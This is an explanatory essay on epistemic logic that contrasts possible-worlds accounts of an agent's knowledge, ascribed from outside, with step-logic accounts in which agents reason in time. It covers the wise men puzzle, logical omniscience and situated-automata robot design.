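# External and internal reasoning in formal models of agents

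## What does an epistemic logic say that an agent knows?

Epistemic logic studies knowledge and belief. Its formulas can express that Ann knows a fact, that Bob does not, or that Ann knows that Bob does not, and its axioms and rules determine which of these statements follow from which. Philosophers developed the subject, and economists, computer scientists and AI researchers later took it up because bargaining, games and computer networks all involve parties who must act on partial information about the world and each other. An "agent" may be a person, a program or a robot. In the widely used textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) ascribe knowledge even to wires. Critics object that such agents never do any reasoning, and judging that objection requires knowing how the logic defines knowledge.

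Modern epistemic logic goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright, who proposed a formal analysis in 1951, and above all to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka explained knowledge in terms of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes the book as the field's foundational text.

### Knowledge as truth in every remaining world

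The language starts from simple sentences, such as p and q, which stand for facts such as "it is raining". Logicians combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and add an operator K, so that Kp means "the agent knows that p". With several agents, each has its own operator, written K₁, K₂ and so on. Since K can stand in front of any formula, including one that contains a K, the language can express knowledge about knowledge. For instance, K₁¬K₂p means that agent 1 knows that agent 2 does not know p.

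A possible-worlds model, which logicians also call a Kripke model, gives these formulas their truth values. It consists of a set of worlds, a record of which simple sentences are true at each world, and for each agent a relation that links every world to the worlds the agent cannot rule out there, given the information he has. "Not", "and" and "if … then" work at each world as they do in ordinary logic. The clause for K, with φ standing for any formula, is this:

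Kφ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world that the agent cannot rule out at w.

An example with two worlds, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia, illustrates the clause. Zoe can hear a yard but cannot see it. The yard has a hen that clucks all the time. It has no dog, but for all Zoe can hear, it might have one that never barks. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard", q "there is a bird in the yard" and r "there is a dog in the yard". Zoe's hearing leaves two possible worlds: w₁, where p, q and r are all true, and the actual world w₂, where p and q are true and r is false. She cannot tell them apart.

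To find out whether Zoe knows that there is a bird in the yard, someone with the model checks whether q is true at both w₁ and w₂. It is, so Kq is true. Kr is false because r is false at w₂, and K¬r is false because ¬r is false at w₁, so Zoe does not know whether there is a dog. These checks change nothing in Zoe. Kq was true before anyone looked, and she may never have thought the word "bird".

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives a procedure that lets a computer do the looking up. The computer takes the parts of the formula in order, starting with the simplest, and labels each world with either that part or its negation. A world gets the label Kφ exactly when every world linked to it already has the label φ. The number of steps is at most the number of parts times the size of the model, counting both worlds and links. In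 Zoe's case, Kq has two parts (q and Kq), and the model has two worlds and four links, since each world also links to itself, so the procedure takes at most twelve steps. Larger models can require many more steps, and models can grow very large because n simple sentences allow up to 2ⁿ different combinations of truth and falsity.

### Closure, and the rule that every theorem is known

Two general principles follow from the clause for K. Logicians call one of them the closure axiom, or simply axiom K:

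> If Kp and K(p → q), then Kq.

To prove the axiom, suppose Kp and K(p → q) are both true at w. Then p and p → q are both true at every world the agent cannot rule out at w. Whenever both are true at a world, q is true there too, so q is true at every world the agent cannot rule out. By the clause for K, Kq is therefore true at w. For example, Zoe knows that if there is a hen in the yard, there is a bird in the yard, because this is true at both her worlds. She also knows that there is a hen. By the axiom, she knows that there is a bird, which is the same result the lookup gave.

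The other principle is the rule that if φ is a theorem of the logic, then so is Kφ. A theorem is true at every world of every model, so it is true at every world an agent cannot rule out. Zoe therefore knows every theorem, including those thousands of symbols long. The rule does not apply to formulas that merely happen to be true, such as the one stating that there is no dog in the yard, which Zoe does not know.

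Most work on knowledge uses a stronger system, S5, which adds that whatever an agent knows is true, that he knows what he knows, and that he knows what he does not know. Each addition corresponds to a condition on the relation between worlds. The first, for example, corresponds to every world being linked to itself. Philosophers have disputed the additions, especially the last, and a logician who rejects one can drop the matching condition. But closure and the rule about theorems hold whatever relation one chooses, as Fagin and colleagues point out.

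### The three wise men

A well-known puzzle shows how much follows from the definition. Drapkin and Perlis (1986), in *A Preliminary Excursion into Step logics*, credit it to the computer scientist John McCarthy and think any reasonable model of knowledge ought to solve it. To test three wise men, a king puts a white or black spot on each man's forehead, so that each can see the other two spots but not his own. He tells them all that at least one spot is white, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows the colour of his own spot. In one version, which Fagin and colleagues set as an exercise, the king asks the men one after another. In the simultaneous version, used here, all three can answer each time he asks. All the spots are in fact white. Nobody speaks the first two times, and the third time all three announce "white".

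McCarthy (1987), in *Formalization of two Puzzles Involving Knowledge*, wrote the puzzle in first-order logic, with possible worlds as objects the formulas refer to directly. To do so, he needed ways to express what the men at first do not know and what changes when someone learns something. A version with muddy children in place of wise men has become the usual textbook example, and the solution Fagin and colleagues give for it applies unchanged to the wise men.

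Three letters describe each world, one for each man's spot, so BWW is the world in which man 1 has a black spot and the others have white ones. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. Each man sees every spot except his own, so the only other world he cannot tell from the actual one is the one that differs in his letter alone. In WWW, man 1 cannot rule out BWW, man 2 cannot rule out WBW, and man 3 cannot rule out WWB. Drawing the worlds as points, with a line between any two that some man cannot tell apart, gives a cube.

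| Event | Worlds that drop out | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the king speaks | none | 8 |
| The king announces that at least one spot is white | BBB | 7 |
| First silence | WBB, BWB, BBW | 4 |
| Second silence | BWW, WBW, WWB | 1 |

The king's announcement removes BBB. In WBB, man 1 would see two black spots, and the only other world consistent with what he saw would be BBB. Since BBB has been removed, he would know that his spot was white and would speak at the first asking. Nobody does, which removes WBB and, by the same reasoning, BWB and BBW. In BWW, man 2 would see one black spot and one white one, so he could not tell BWW from BBW by sight. But the first silence removed BBW, so at the second asking he would know his colour and speak, as would man 3. Nobody speaks, which removes BWW and, by the same reasoning, WBW and WWB. Only WWW is left. Each man's spot is white at every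 world he cannot rule out, so K₁("man 1's spot is white") is true, and so are the corresponding formulas for K₂ and K₃.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain what the king's announcement adds when every man can already see two white spots. Before the king speaks, everyone knows that there is a white spot, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but they do not all know that everyone knows that everyone knows it. Man 1 cannot rule out BWW. In BWW, man 2 could not rule out BBW, and in BBW, man 3 could not rule out BBB. So for all man 1 knows, man 2 may consider it possible that man 3 sees no white spot. A public announcement makes the fact common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Had the king said nothing, all eight worlds would have stayed in the model.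 In each of them every man has an alternative with his own colour reversed, so no man could name his colour whatever the spots were, and the men's silence would rule nothing out.

The solution assumes that every man has completed all his deductions before each silence. A silence is evidence against a world only if someone would have spoken in that world, and he would have spoken only if he had worked out his colour by then. If men 2 and 3 were slow, and in BWW would still have been thinking at the second asking, they would be silent in both BWW and WWW, and man 1 could not use their silence to tell the two apart. Each man must also be able to count on the others to finish their deductions in time. With three white spots, on Fagin and colleagues' analysis, everyone must know that everyone knows that all three men can see, hear and do the necessary reasoning.

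The table doesn't represent the men's reasoning. As soon as worlds are eliminated, each man knows everything that holds in all the worlds that remain. In *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem*, Elgot-Drapkin (1991) complained that earlier formal treatments had ignored the time this reasoning takes, and offered one in which the men draw conclusions step by step.

### Logical omniscience

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. Every agent in a possible-worlds model is logically omniscient. Suppose ψ follows logically from φ. Then φ → ψ is a theorem, so the agent knows it by the rule about theorems. If the agent also knows φ, then by closure it knows ψ. The same result follows directly from the clause for K. Since ψ is true at every world where φ is true, if φ holds at all the worlds the agent cannot rule out, then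 so does ψ, however long the shortest proof of ψ from φ is.

van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example. Take an agent who knows today's date, what day of the week it is, and the rules of the calendar, leap years included. That agent knows on what day of the week 26 July 5018 will fall. The answer is Sunday, and by the definition any reader with a calendar and a grasp of leap years knew it before reaching this sentence. Codes are a harder case. Many of them are safe only because an intruder who has a large number in front of him cannot find its prime factors in any reasonable time. But the factors follow from the number and the laws of arithmetic, so if the intruder knows those, closure credits him with the factors as well.

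Early in *Knowledge and Belief*, Hintikka called it "clearly inadmissible" to infer that a man knows q merely because he knows p and q follows from p, since he may fail to see the connection. Hintikka therefore reinterpreted what the logic establishes. He proposed that denying a remote theorem is "indefensible" for someone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory but has no idea of the theorem, meaning that argument could correct him. Hintikka did not want to call such a person inconsistent, since he is not irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that few philosophers were satisfied with this. Some objected that "indefensible" blames a proposition when the fault lies in the person's limited powers of reasoning.

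### Implicit and explicit belief

Much of the later literature keeps the definition but takes K to describe what is implicit in an agent's information. The same issue arises for belief, so the usual terms cover both knowledge and belief. Logicians write B for "believes" and give it the same clause as K, except that the actual world need not be among those the agent leaves open, so beliefs can be false. Closure and the rule about theorems still hold, and the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

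Implicit belief is whatever follows from an agent's information, while explicit belief is what the agent actually holds and can use, for instance to answer a question. Halpern and Moses at first used "implicit knowledge" for what a group would know if its members pooled all they knew. They renamed that "distributed knowledge" to avoid confusion with how Hector Levesque and others used the term.

By these definitions Zoe implicitly believes that there is a bird in the yard. Whether she believes it explicitly depends on facts about her that the two-world model leaves out. The wise men need more than implicit belief, because they have to speak. Fagin and colleagues give the example of a muddy child who is not particularly bright. The answer may follow from everything he has seen and heard, but he will still say "No" if he has not worked it out. Similarly, eliminating worlds establishes that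 each wise man's colour follows from his information, but we need an extra assumption to conclude that he will say "white".

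## What is the objection that the reasoning happens outside the agent?

Critics object that in the possible-worlds solution to the wise men puzzle, whoever uses the model does all the reasoning and the wise men do none. The objection's main proponents are the computer scientists Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis and their collaborators, who wanted a logic that a robot could use for its own thinking while the world around it changed.

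Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, grant that ordinary logic is good at modelling a reasoner "from afar, as a meta-theory about the agent". A meta-theory describes an agent's reasoning from outside, while the agent theory is the reasoning the agent itself carries out. The two can have very different properties. A meta-theory should be consistent, like any scientific theory, but the agent theory of an ordinary fallible reasoner will probably contain contradictions. For example, a meta-theory can consistently include the statement "at noon the agent believes both that the shop is open and that it is shut".

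Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis object to what logicians usually study. A prover starts from axioms and derives theorems one after another: first p, later p → q, later still q. They picture each theorem dropping into a "final tray of conclusions". Logicians ask whether q ends up in the tray, but seldom whether it got there within ten steps or by what route. Anyone who then treats the contents of the tray as the agent's beliefs leaves out how the agent would have had to reach them and how long that would have taken.

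Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues make the same point in *Active Logics* by calling most logics "static". A static logic may have inference rules, but its set of theorems stays the same no matter how, or whether, anyone proves them. Traditionally, a separate program called an inference engine searches for the proofs, and many different engines can serve the same logic. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues think this separation fails for everyday reasoning because some conclusions depend on when the reasoner reaches them. For example, someone who has spent fifteen minutes on a chore without finishing may conclude that it is time to give up. A fixed set of theorems can't include that conclusion, because only someone who has just spent those fifteen minutes is justified in drawing it.

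These complaints rest on a contrast between external and internal accounts. In an external account, the modeller determines the agent's conclusions by applying a definition. In an internal account, the agent reaches its conclusions itself, through steps that start from what it holds at the time. The clause for K is the only explanation in the model for why Zoe knows that there is a bird in the yard. The model contains no earlier belief that led her to this knowledge and no moment when she acquired it. The objection is that such a model leaves out reasoning altogether, although its users often present it as a model of reasoners.

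*A Preliminary Excursion into Step logics* gives a case that shows how the omission can matter. Two agents must find out whether a statement C is true. Each can derive C and can reason about the other's abilities. Each works out that the other can derive C, assumes that the other has already done so, and relaxes, so neither derives it. In a possible-worlds model where C follows from what both agents know, both know C from the start, so this mistake cannot occur.

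The objection's scope within epistemic logic is less clear than its proponents suggest. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues adopt what they call the "directness" hypothesis, by which a logic's theorems are themselves the agent's beliefs, and they set aside theories whose theorems are only statements about the agent. Read strictly, this exempts most epistemic logic from the objection, since Kq is a statement about Zoe and nobody supposes that she thinks it. Yet they also fault several logics of belief because the agents in them reach all their conclusions instantaneously. They remark that one of these, by Gerhard Lakemeyer, provides an "external view" of a limited reasoner, whereas their own logic is for the limited reasoner to use. There are therefore two complaints. The first is that a static logic misrepresents how beliefs arise when it is used as the agent's own reasoning. The second is only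 that epistemic logic, used as a description from outside, leaves out how beliefs arise, which is a fault if K is supposed to represent what the agent has worked out. Defenders of the standard models reply that K was never meant to represent this.

The contrast has stayed central to this group's work. In *The internal reasoning of robots*, Perlis, Brody and colleagues (2017) argue for examining "the internal processes that robots might actually use" to draw inferences in time to act on them. They expect this to be relevant to older problems too, including reasoning with a contradiction present. They think the key is a notion of time that evolves inside the reasoner.

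### Four demands on an internal account

None of these authors lists what an internal account must contain. We sort their requirements into four groups, which we call state, cause, time and self-reference. Whether these are the right conditions for calling an inference the agent's own is a separate question.

At any moment the agent holds a finite set of sentences. This would be impossible if its beliefs were closed under logical consequence, since an agent that believes p would also believe "p and p", "p and p and p", and so on forever. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis want the set to be small as well as finite, though they admit that their early systems do not achieve this. *Logic for a Lifetime* (Perlis 1994) gives an example of why it matters which sentences the agent holds. You have the combination to a lock, but the lock does not open. Either you have misremembered the combination or someone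 told you the wrong one, so you try variations, such as reversing the numbers. To do that you must still have the original numbers in mind, even though you no longer trust them.

Rules applied to the agent's present beliefs produce its next set of beliefs. Perlis contrasts this with what he calls the standard model of changing one's mind, in which an agent alternates between having every conclusion that follows from its axioms and a phase in which inference stops while new information is added and beliefs that have lost their support are removed. Perlis imagines his four-year-old son telling him that Bill Clinton is six feet eight inches tall. He rejects this because the boy often exaggerates and the news would constantly mention it if a president were that tall. When a television meteorologist says that the temperature fell to one degree below zero overnight, he accepts it without any apparent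 inference. Deciding which new information to trust therefore takes ordinary reasoning from what one already believes, so inference cannot stop during the decision. The standard model may give the right beliefs before and after the boy speaks, but it omits the reasoning in between.

Each step of reasoning takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. The standard example in this literature is Dudley, who has to save Nell from an oncoming train. Every second he spends planning leaves him one second less to act. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step logics* points out that a reasoner in his position may even take too long to deduce that a plan will take too long. Logicians such as James Allen and Drew McDermott had already developed ways to represent times and events, but in their systems the time that the formulas describe has no connection with the time it takes to prove them. With such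 a logic, Dudley could prove that a rescue begun by noon would succeed, but finish the proof after noon, when it was too late to use it. The paper describes what is missing as the ability to reason *in* time as well as *about* time. An agent with this ability must give up some of its conclusions merely because time has passed. For example, if it correctly concludes "It is now 3 pm", it must drop that conclusion by 3:15.

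Self-reference is the agent's ability to represent and use the fact that it has, or has not, reached a conclusion. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis use an example from the AI researcher Robert Moore, in which a man is asked whether he has a brother. He reasons, "If I had a brother, I would know it. I don't know that I have one. So I don't." The second premise is about his own beliefs, so he has to inspect them to get it.

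He cannot easily have that premise at the same step it describes. Suppose his beliefs at step 5 included the belief that he does not know, at step 5, that he has a brother. He could add this only after checking the rest of his step-5 beliefs, and adding it would change the set he had just checked. He also fails to know infinitely many other things, and if he recorded his ignorance of each one in the same set, the set would no longer be finite. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis conclude that an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs has to come slightly later than the beliefs themselves. At step 6 the man can know that he did not know of a brother at step 5, and at step 7 he can conclude that he has none.

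The demand for self-reference also explains why a more detailed meta-theory would not satisfy these critics. An observer could put a time next to every belief and record what the man concluded at each step. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis do this themselves, and regard this outside record as their guarantee that they have been honest about what they mean by the agent's reasoning. But the man can't use the observer's record. To reason about how long he has been thinking, he needs the times to appear in his own language.

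### An agent can be omniscient or idle without being both

This objection is different from the complaint about logical omniscience. It concerns how an agent reaches its conclusions, whereas omniscience concerns which conclusions the agent has, and either fault can occur without the other. The two are easy to confuse, and the objection's proponents encourage the confusion. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis introduce omniscience as the problem that traditional approaches suffer from, and Perlis blames it for the failure to treat changes of belief properly.

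Suppose Zoe starts with one belief, p ∧ (p → q), where p means that there is a hen in the yard and q means that there is a bird. Suppose also that her beliefs are closed under a single weak rule: if she believes a conjunction, she believes each half of it. She then also believes p and p → q, but not q, which would take a further rule, so she is far from omniscient. Yet she has inferred nothing. The modeller has defined her beliefs as the smallest set that contains the original sentence and is closed under the rule, so p belongs to the set just as the original sentence does, and she never believed the conjunction without also believing p.

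In Kurt Konolige's model of belief, for example, an agent's beliefs are closed under rules that need not be logically complete. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues say the model leaves out the time inference takes, on the assumption that an agent can finish computing quickly compared with the speed at which it acts. They say that in such logics generally, the tray is "catching less" but is still a final tray. Weakening the rules can therefore eliminate omniscience without answering the objection that the reasoning happens outside the agent.

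The opposite case is an agent that draws its own inferences and eventually reaches every conclusion that follows. The simplest agent that Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis study deals only in tautologies, the formulas of propositional logic that are true whatever the facts. It starts with no beliefs. At each step it receives more axioms and applies modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) to what it already has. At step i it has received only the axioms with fewer than i connectives, built from letters numbered below i. For example, p₀ → (p₀ → p₀) has two connectives, so it arrives at step 3. Every tautology has a finite proof, so all the axioms in that proof arrive by some step, and the agent eventually proves the tautology.

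Given unlimited time, then, this agent comes to believe every tautology, but it never believes them all at once. After any number of steps it believes only finitely many formulas, so it still lacks infinitely many tautologies. At step 2, for example, it does not yet believe p₀ → (p₀ → p₀), which an agent in a possible-worlds model must know. This difference is invisible if one looks only at the limit. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step logics* therefore asks what an agent can know within a definite time, "whether that be 10 seconds, or 10 years". Time was also a practical concern. On an IBM PC-AT, a 1980s personal computer, the agent accumulated so many theorems in a few steps that the machine could hardly go on.

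This agent has a finite state, rules that produce the next state from the last, and steps that take time. It lacks self-reference because its language cannot mention steps, which only the meta-theory records. It infers, but it cannot notice that it has spent a hundred steps without proving what it set out to prove.

Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues suggest in a footnote that "prescience" would be a better word than "omniscience" for the property they object to. It does fit their objection better, because a real agent might eventually draw all the same conclusions as an idealised agent, but the idealised agent has them already.

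### Whose model is it?

Guillaume Aucher uses the word "internal" for something else. Aucher (2010), in *An Internal Version of Epistemic Logic*, is concerned with who builds the model. In his example, Yann and Alice are in a room with a coin in a closed box. Alice opens the box and looks at the coin while Yann is not paying attention. Yann suspects nothing, and Alice knows that he suspects nothing. How to model the result depends on where the modeller stands, and Aucher distinguishes three points of view:

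- From the **internal** point of view, the modeller is one of the agents. Her model represents the situation as she sees it, and it may be wrong.
- From the **perfect external** point of view, the modeller is an outsider who knows everything, both the actual state of the world and what each agent believes.
- From the **imperfect external** point of view, the modeller is an outsider who has to find things out, for instance by watching the agents and asking them questions. She may be mistaken or unsure.

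Suppose the coin is heads up. An outsider who knows everything can model the situation with three worlds. In the actual world, the coin is heads and Alice has looked, and she can rule out the other two worlds. In those two, nobody has looked, and the coin is heads in one and tails in the other. Yann considers only those two possible and wrongly rules out the actual world. If Yann builds the model, he needs only his two worlds, and in his model Alice does not know how the coin lies. Aucher compares the modeller's position to a frame of reference in physics. A ball dropped from the mast of a moving ship falls in a straight line as seen from the deck and in a curve as seen from the harbour.

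Standard epistemic logic takes the perfect external point of view. Aucher observes that the best-known theories of artificial agents do too, including Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of intention and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's belief–desire–intention architecture. He finds this at odds with the aim of putting these theories into machines. A robot in the room with the coin cannot consult a model in which someone has already marked the actual world. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis have a similar worry about robots, but Aucher's remedy does not meet their objection. The modelling agent in his logic has a set of possible worlds, each with further worlds attached to represent what the other agents believe. The logic keeps the usual clause for belief, so in Yann's own model he believes all the consequences of his beliefs at once, without deriving them step by step.

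The two distinctions also don't match when an external point of view describes an agent that does its own inferring. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's meta-theory for their tautology-proving agent determines, for every formula and every step, whether the agent has proved that formula by then, which makes it a perfect external point of view in Aucher's terms.

### Internalism about justification

In epistemology, internalism is the view that a belief can be justified only by things available to the believer, such as her experiences and the reasons she could find by reflecting. Externalists allow other facts to count. For instance, a belief might be justified because it came from a reliable process, even if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable.

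That dispute is about whether a belief has good enough support, while the objection to epistemic logic is about whether the agent did anything to arrive at the belief. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis do not discuss justification. They do not distinguish knowledge from belief, and they expect their agents to reason from premises that may be false.

An externalist can therefore fully accept the objection. She may hold that a robot's conclusions are justified because its rules are reliable, whether or not the robot can defend those rules, and still insist that the robot has to apply them. An internalist can say that Zoe has an excellent reason to believe there is a bird in the yard, and would find that reason as soon as she thought about the clucking, but that she has not yet thought about it.

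## Why do defenders of the standard models ascribe knowledge from outside?

Computer scientists who use epistemic logic to design systems largely agree with the critics that the agents in their models derive nothing, but they reply that they never meant K to stand for something an agent derives. Halpern and Moses think that what a processor should be said to know depends on the purpose of the analysis. It may be only the facts written in a designated part of its storage, or it may be whatever follows from the information it has. They use the second definition in most of their own work.

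### Knowledge as a matter of local state

*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) starts from a system whose components may be sensors, robots, computer processes or people. At any moment each component is in some local state, and the global state consists of all the local states and the state of the environment. A component knows a fact in a given global state if the fact is true in every global state of the system in which that component has the same local state. This is the possible-worlds clause, where the global states a component cannot rule out are those in which it has the same local state.

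Take a flood sensor in a cellar whose whole local state is one bit. The bit is 1 only when water touches the sensor, and water coming in at the door needs a minute to get that far. The system then has three possible global states:

| Floor | Bit | Does the sensor know that the floor is wet? |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 0 | no |
| wet, but not yet at the sensor | 0 | no |
| wet | 1 | yes |

When the bit is 1, the floor is wet in the only global state with that bit, so the sensor knows that the floor is wet. When the bit is 0, the floor may be dry or wet, so the sensor does not know which. But in both global states where the bit is 0, the sensor does not know that the floor is wet, so it knows that it does not know this. It also knows every theorem of logic. The sensor can know all this with one bit because it does not have to store any of the knowledge.

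What the sensor knows also depends on facts outside it. Suppose a short circuit could set the bit to 1 on a dry floor. The system would then have a fourth global state, and a sensor whose bit was 1 would no longer know that the floor was wet, even though its own state would be the same.

Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external. The designer uses it to reason about the system, but a process "cannot answer questions based on its knowledge" in this sense. They add that "time is external to the system, just like knowledge". Their model numbers the moments of each run, but no component needs a clock. If a designer puts a clock reading into every local state, each component knows the time, but it still does no reasoning that the clock could measure.

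Philosophers had objected that S5 treats people as perfect reasoners who are always aware of their own ignorance. Fagin and colleagues answer that the axioms are not controversial for the external notion, and the flood sensor supports this. Halpern and Moses note that even a processor whose view never changes, like a sensor whose bit has stuck, knows every fact that is true at all times in every run of the system. They acknowledge that the definition ascribes knowledge to processors that need not be "aware" of it or compute anything to obtain it.

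### What a designer gains

Engineers already argued informally that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows its packet has arrived, so it can discard the packet and send the next one. According to Halpern and Moses, formal proofs about such systems nevertheless avoided mentioning knowledge, which made them hard to follow. The external definition makes the informal argument exact.

Ascribing knowledge from outside is especially useful for proving that something cannot be done. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win only if they attack together, neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too, and the messenger who carries their notes may be captured on the way. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack under any such plan.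 It cannot be zero, since the second general would not have heard of the attack. Whoever sent the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had been lost. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other would attack too. They would then attack after fewer delivered messages than the minimum, which is a contradiction. Halpern and Moses trace the impossibility to common knowledge, which a guaranteed joint attack requires and which messages that may be lost cannot produce.

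This result holds for real generals because the generals in the model are omniscient. The definition credits an agent with knowing everything its information implies, so if an agent does not know something, no amount of thinking would reveal it. A real general with the same information can do no better. Positive results do not carry over in the same way, because a real general may not have worked out everything an ideal one knows. Halpern, Moses and Vardi concede that ascribed knowledge is not enough for an agent that must act on it.

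A designer can also use the definition to find out which states of knowledge a system can get into. Fagin and colleagues consider two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact p about their environment, such as "it is raining in San Francisco". Alice does not know whether p is true. But she does know how Bob's knowledge depends on p: if p is true, he knows that it is, and if p is false, he is unaware of that. In symbols, with A for Alice and B for Bob:

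> ¬K_A p ∧ ¬K_A ¬p ∧ K_A((p ∧ K_B p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬K_B ¬p))

The formula is consistent with the axioms of S5. Yet robots that observe their environment, exchange honest messages and never forget anything cannot reach a state where it holds. Suppose they did, and suppose p is false. Then neither robot knows that p is false. Bob could truthfully send the message "I don't know p", and Alice, who knows that he would know p if it were true, would conclude that it is false. But two robots cannot discover that p is false just by talking if neither knew anything about p beforehand. So p must be true. The same argument works in every situation where Alice has the same information, so she knows p, which contradicts the assumption that she does not.

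Small changes to the system make the state attainable. Let p be "the line between us is up", and suppose Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob now knows p, but Alice doesn't, since for all she knows the message was lost. She also knows that if the line is down, Bob can't tell whether it is down or she sent nothing. This is the state that looked impossible. The earlier argument fails because Bob's message "I don't know p" could not reach Alice over a dead line.

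If Bob has a separate, reliable line back to Alice, and p concerns only her line to him, his message would reach her and the state is still attainable. The argument fails here because Bob learned something about p just from receiving "Hello", although neither robot knew anything about p before. Forgetting also makes the state attainable. Suppose p is true and Bob knows it, and Alice knows that Bob would never forget that p is true but might forget that p is false. Bob tells her that he knows whether p is true, then that he does not know that p is false. As far as Alice can tell, either p is true and Bob knows it, or p is false and he has forgotten.

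Fagin and colleagues prove that the impossibility depends on three assumptions: no component forgets, each component starts from its own independent observation of the environment, and the environment does not affect what can happen in the system afterwards. When all three hold, S5 is incomplete and needs a further axiom, which states that if the components' pooled knowledge rules out some complete description of the environment, then at least one component's own knowledge rules it out. If any one assumption is dropped, every state that S5 allows can occur in some system.

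So a designer who plans for a robot in Alice's state may be planning for something that cannot happen, depending on details such as the wiring. Someone can establish this without knowing how Alice reasons. The informal proof mentions what she would conclude, but the formal model contains only runs and local states, not messages or inferences.

### Reasoning before the machine runs

A designer may also want to build a machine that acts on its knowledge, which takes more than a definition. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal theories of knowledge in AI and robotics*, contrasts two ways to understand what a machine knows. On the usual approach in AI, which he calls the interpreted-symbolic-structures approach, a machine knows a fact if its memory contains a sentence that expresses the fact, or other sentences from which a suitable logic can derive one. On his own situated-automata approach, knowledge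 is a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment over time. Logic serves as a metalanguage for describing that relation and need not be present in the machine.

The interpreted-symbolic-structures approach sounds closer to what the critics want, but it still counts a machine as knowing whatever the machine could derive from its stored sentences, including what it has not derived. Storing sentences is therefore not enough to make the inferences the machine's own.

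In *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) show that a machine can satisfy all of S5 without storing any formulas. They analyse digital circuits down to individual gates and delays, treat the components as agents, and trace how information flows among them. Their programming language, Rex, lets a designer build circuits with provable informational properties.

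The defenders' motive was speed. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) explain in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* that a robot often does not have time to derive facts from a database of premises, or to keep that database up to date, when it must respond continuously to its surroundings. In their approach, a compiler looks for the proofs before the robot is switched on, then turns the results into a circuit that updates in a fixed time at every clock tick.

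An example by Leslie Kaelbling, which *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994), a page from a survey of research on agents, quotes, shows how this works. The designer wants a bit that is on only if the ground is wet. An input bit is on only when it is raining. The designer also states two facts: when it rains the ground is wet, and wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. To complete the example, suppose that a second input bit is on only when the sun is not out, and that ground which is wet at one tick is still wet at the next unless the sun was out at the first. The circuit then needs only two gates and a one-bit memory:

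> new bit = (rain bit OR old bit) AND no-sun bit

Rosenschein's general recipe has the same form. Let M(v) be the condition in the world that value v represents. Let S(φ) be the strongest condition certain to hold one tick after φ holds, and let R(φ) be the value that captures as much of φ as the machine's memory allows. At every tick, the new value is R(S(M(input) ∩ M(old value))), where ∩ means that both conditions hold. In the example, if the old bit is on and the sun is not out, the ground is wet now and will be wet at the next tick, so the new bit is on.

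Rosenschein proves by induction that the machine's states always match the world as intended. The wet-ground bit can start at 0, which stands for no information. If the bit's meaning and the inputs are correct at one tick, its meaning is correct at the next. The inference from rain to wet ground takes place once, in the compiler, and the robot never makes it.

This approach also gives reason to doubt that an agent's finite state has to consist of sentences. In another of Rosenschein's examples, a memory location holds a lower bound on Fred's age, so the value 19 means that Fred is at least 19. Infinitely many statements follow from this, but the machine doesn't need to represent any of them separately. To apply the rule that people may vote at 18, it compares the stored number with 18 and outputs a single bit.

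Action can work in the same way. Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe a robot whose goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, to get a block into a certain room and to avoid bothering people. It pushes the block until the block is stuck in a corner, where pushing would mean hitting a wall. It then gives up its lowest-ranked goal and asks somebody to move the block. Once the block is free, it goes back to pushing. The compiler has already manipulated the goals, and the robot only performs the action paired with the first true condition, though an observer might think that it had weighed up its options.

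This is a serious answer to the problem of Dudley and the train. A rescuer with the right circuit doesn't need to spend time reasoning. The compiler still takes time, and it may not find every useful proof. Rosenschein notes that a programmer can stop it at any stage and get a correct circuit, though perhaps a less informative one. By the definition, the finished machine knows everything that follows from its state, but its circuit uses only the consequences that the compiler found. The approach therefore does the derivation earlier and on a different machine, and it works to the extent that the designer can describe in advance what the robot will face. Kaelbling and Rosenschein go on to consider ways to add planning while the robot runs.

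The induction also assumes that the inputs are correct. If the rain bit can be on when it is dry, the proof fails unless the designer gives the bit a weaker meaning. Rosenschein and Michal Irani worked on a version in which a machine's state makes a condition only probable. They found that components become harder to combine, because a condition that is very likely given one component's state may be very unlikely given another's.

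### Belief as information

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker takes a similar view of people and animals. He holds that they believe something when they are in a state that carries information about the world and disposes them to act in ways that would serve their desires if the information were true. On this account, we can say that a dog that runs to the door when it hears a car believes someone has come home, without supposing that it stores a sentence with that meaning. In *The Problem of Deduction*, a chapter first published in the 1980s, Stalnaker (2012) applies the same pattern of belief and desire to both inquiry and "the naive, unreflective behavior of dogs and children".

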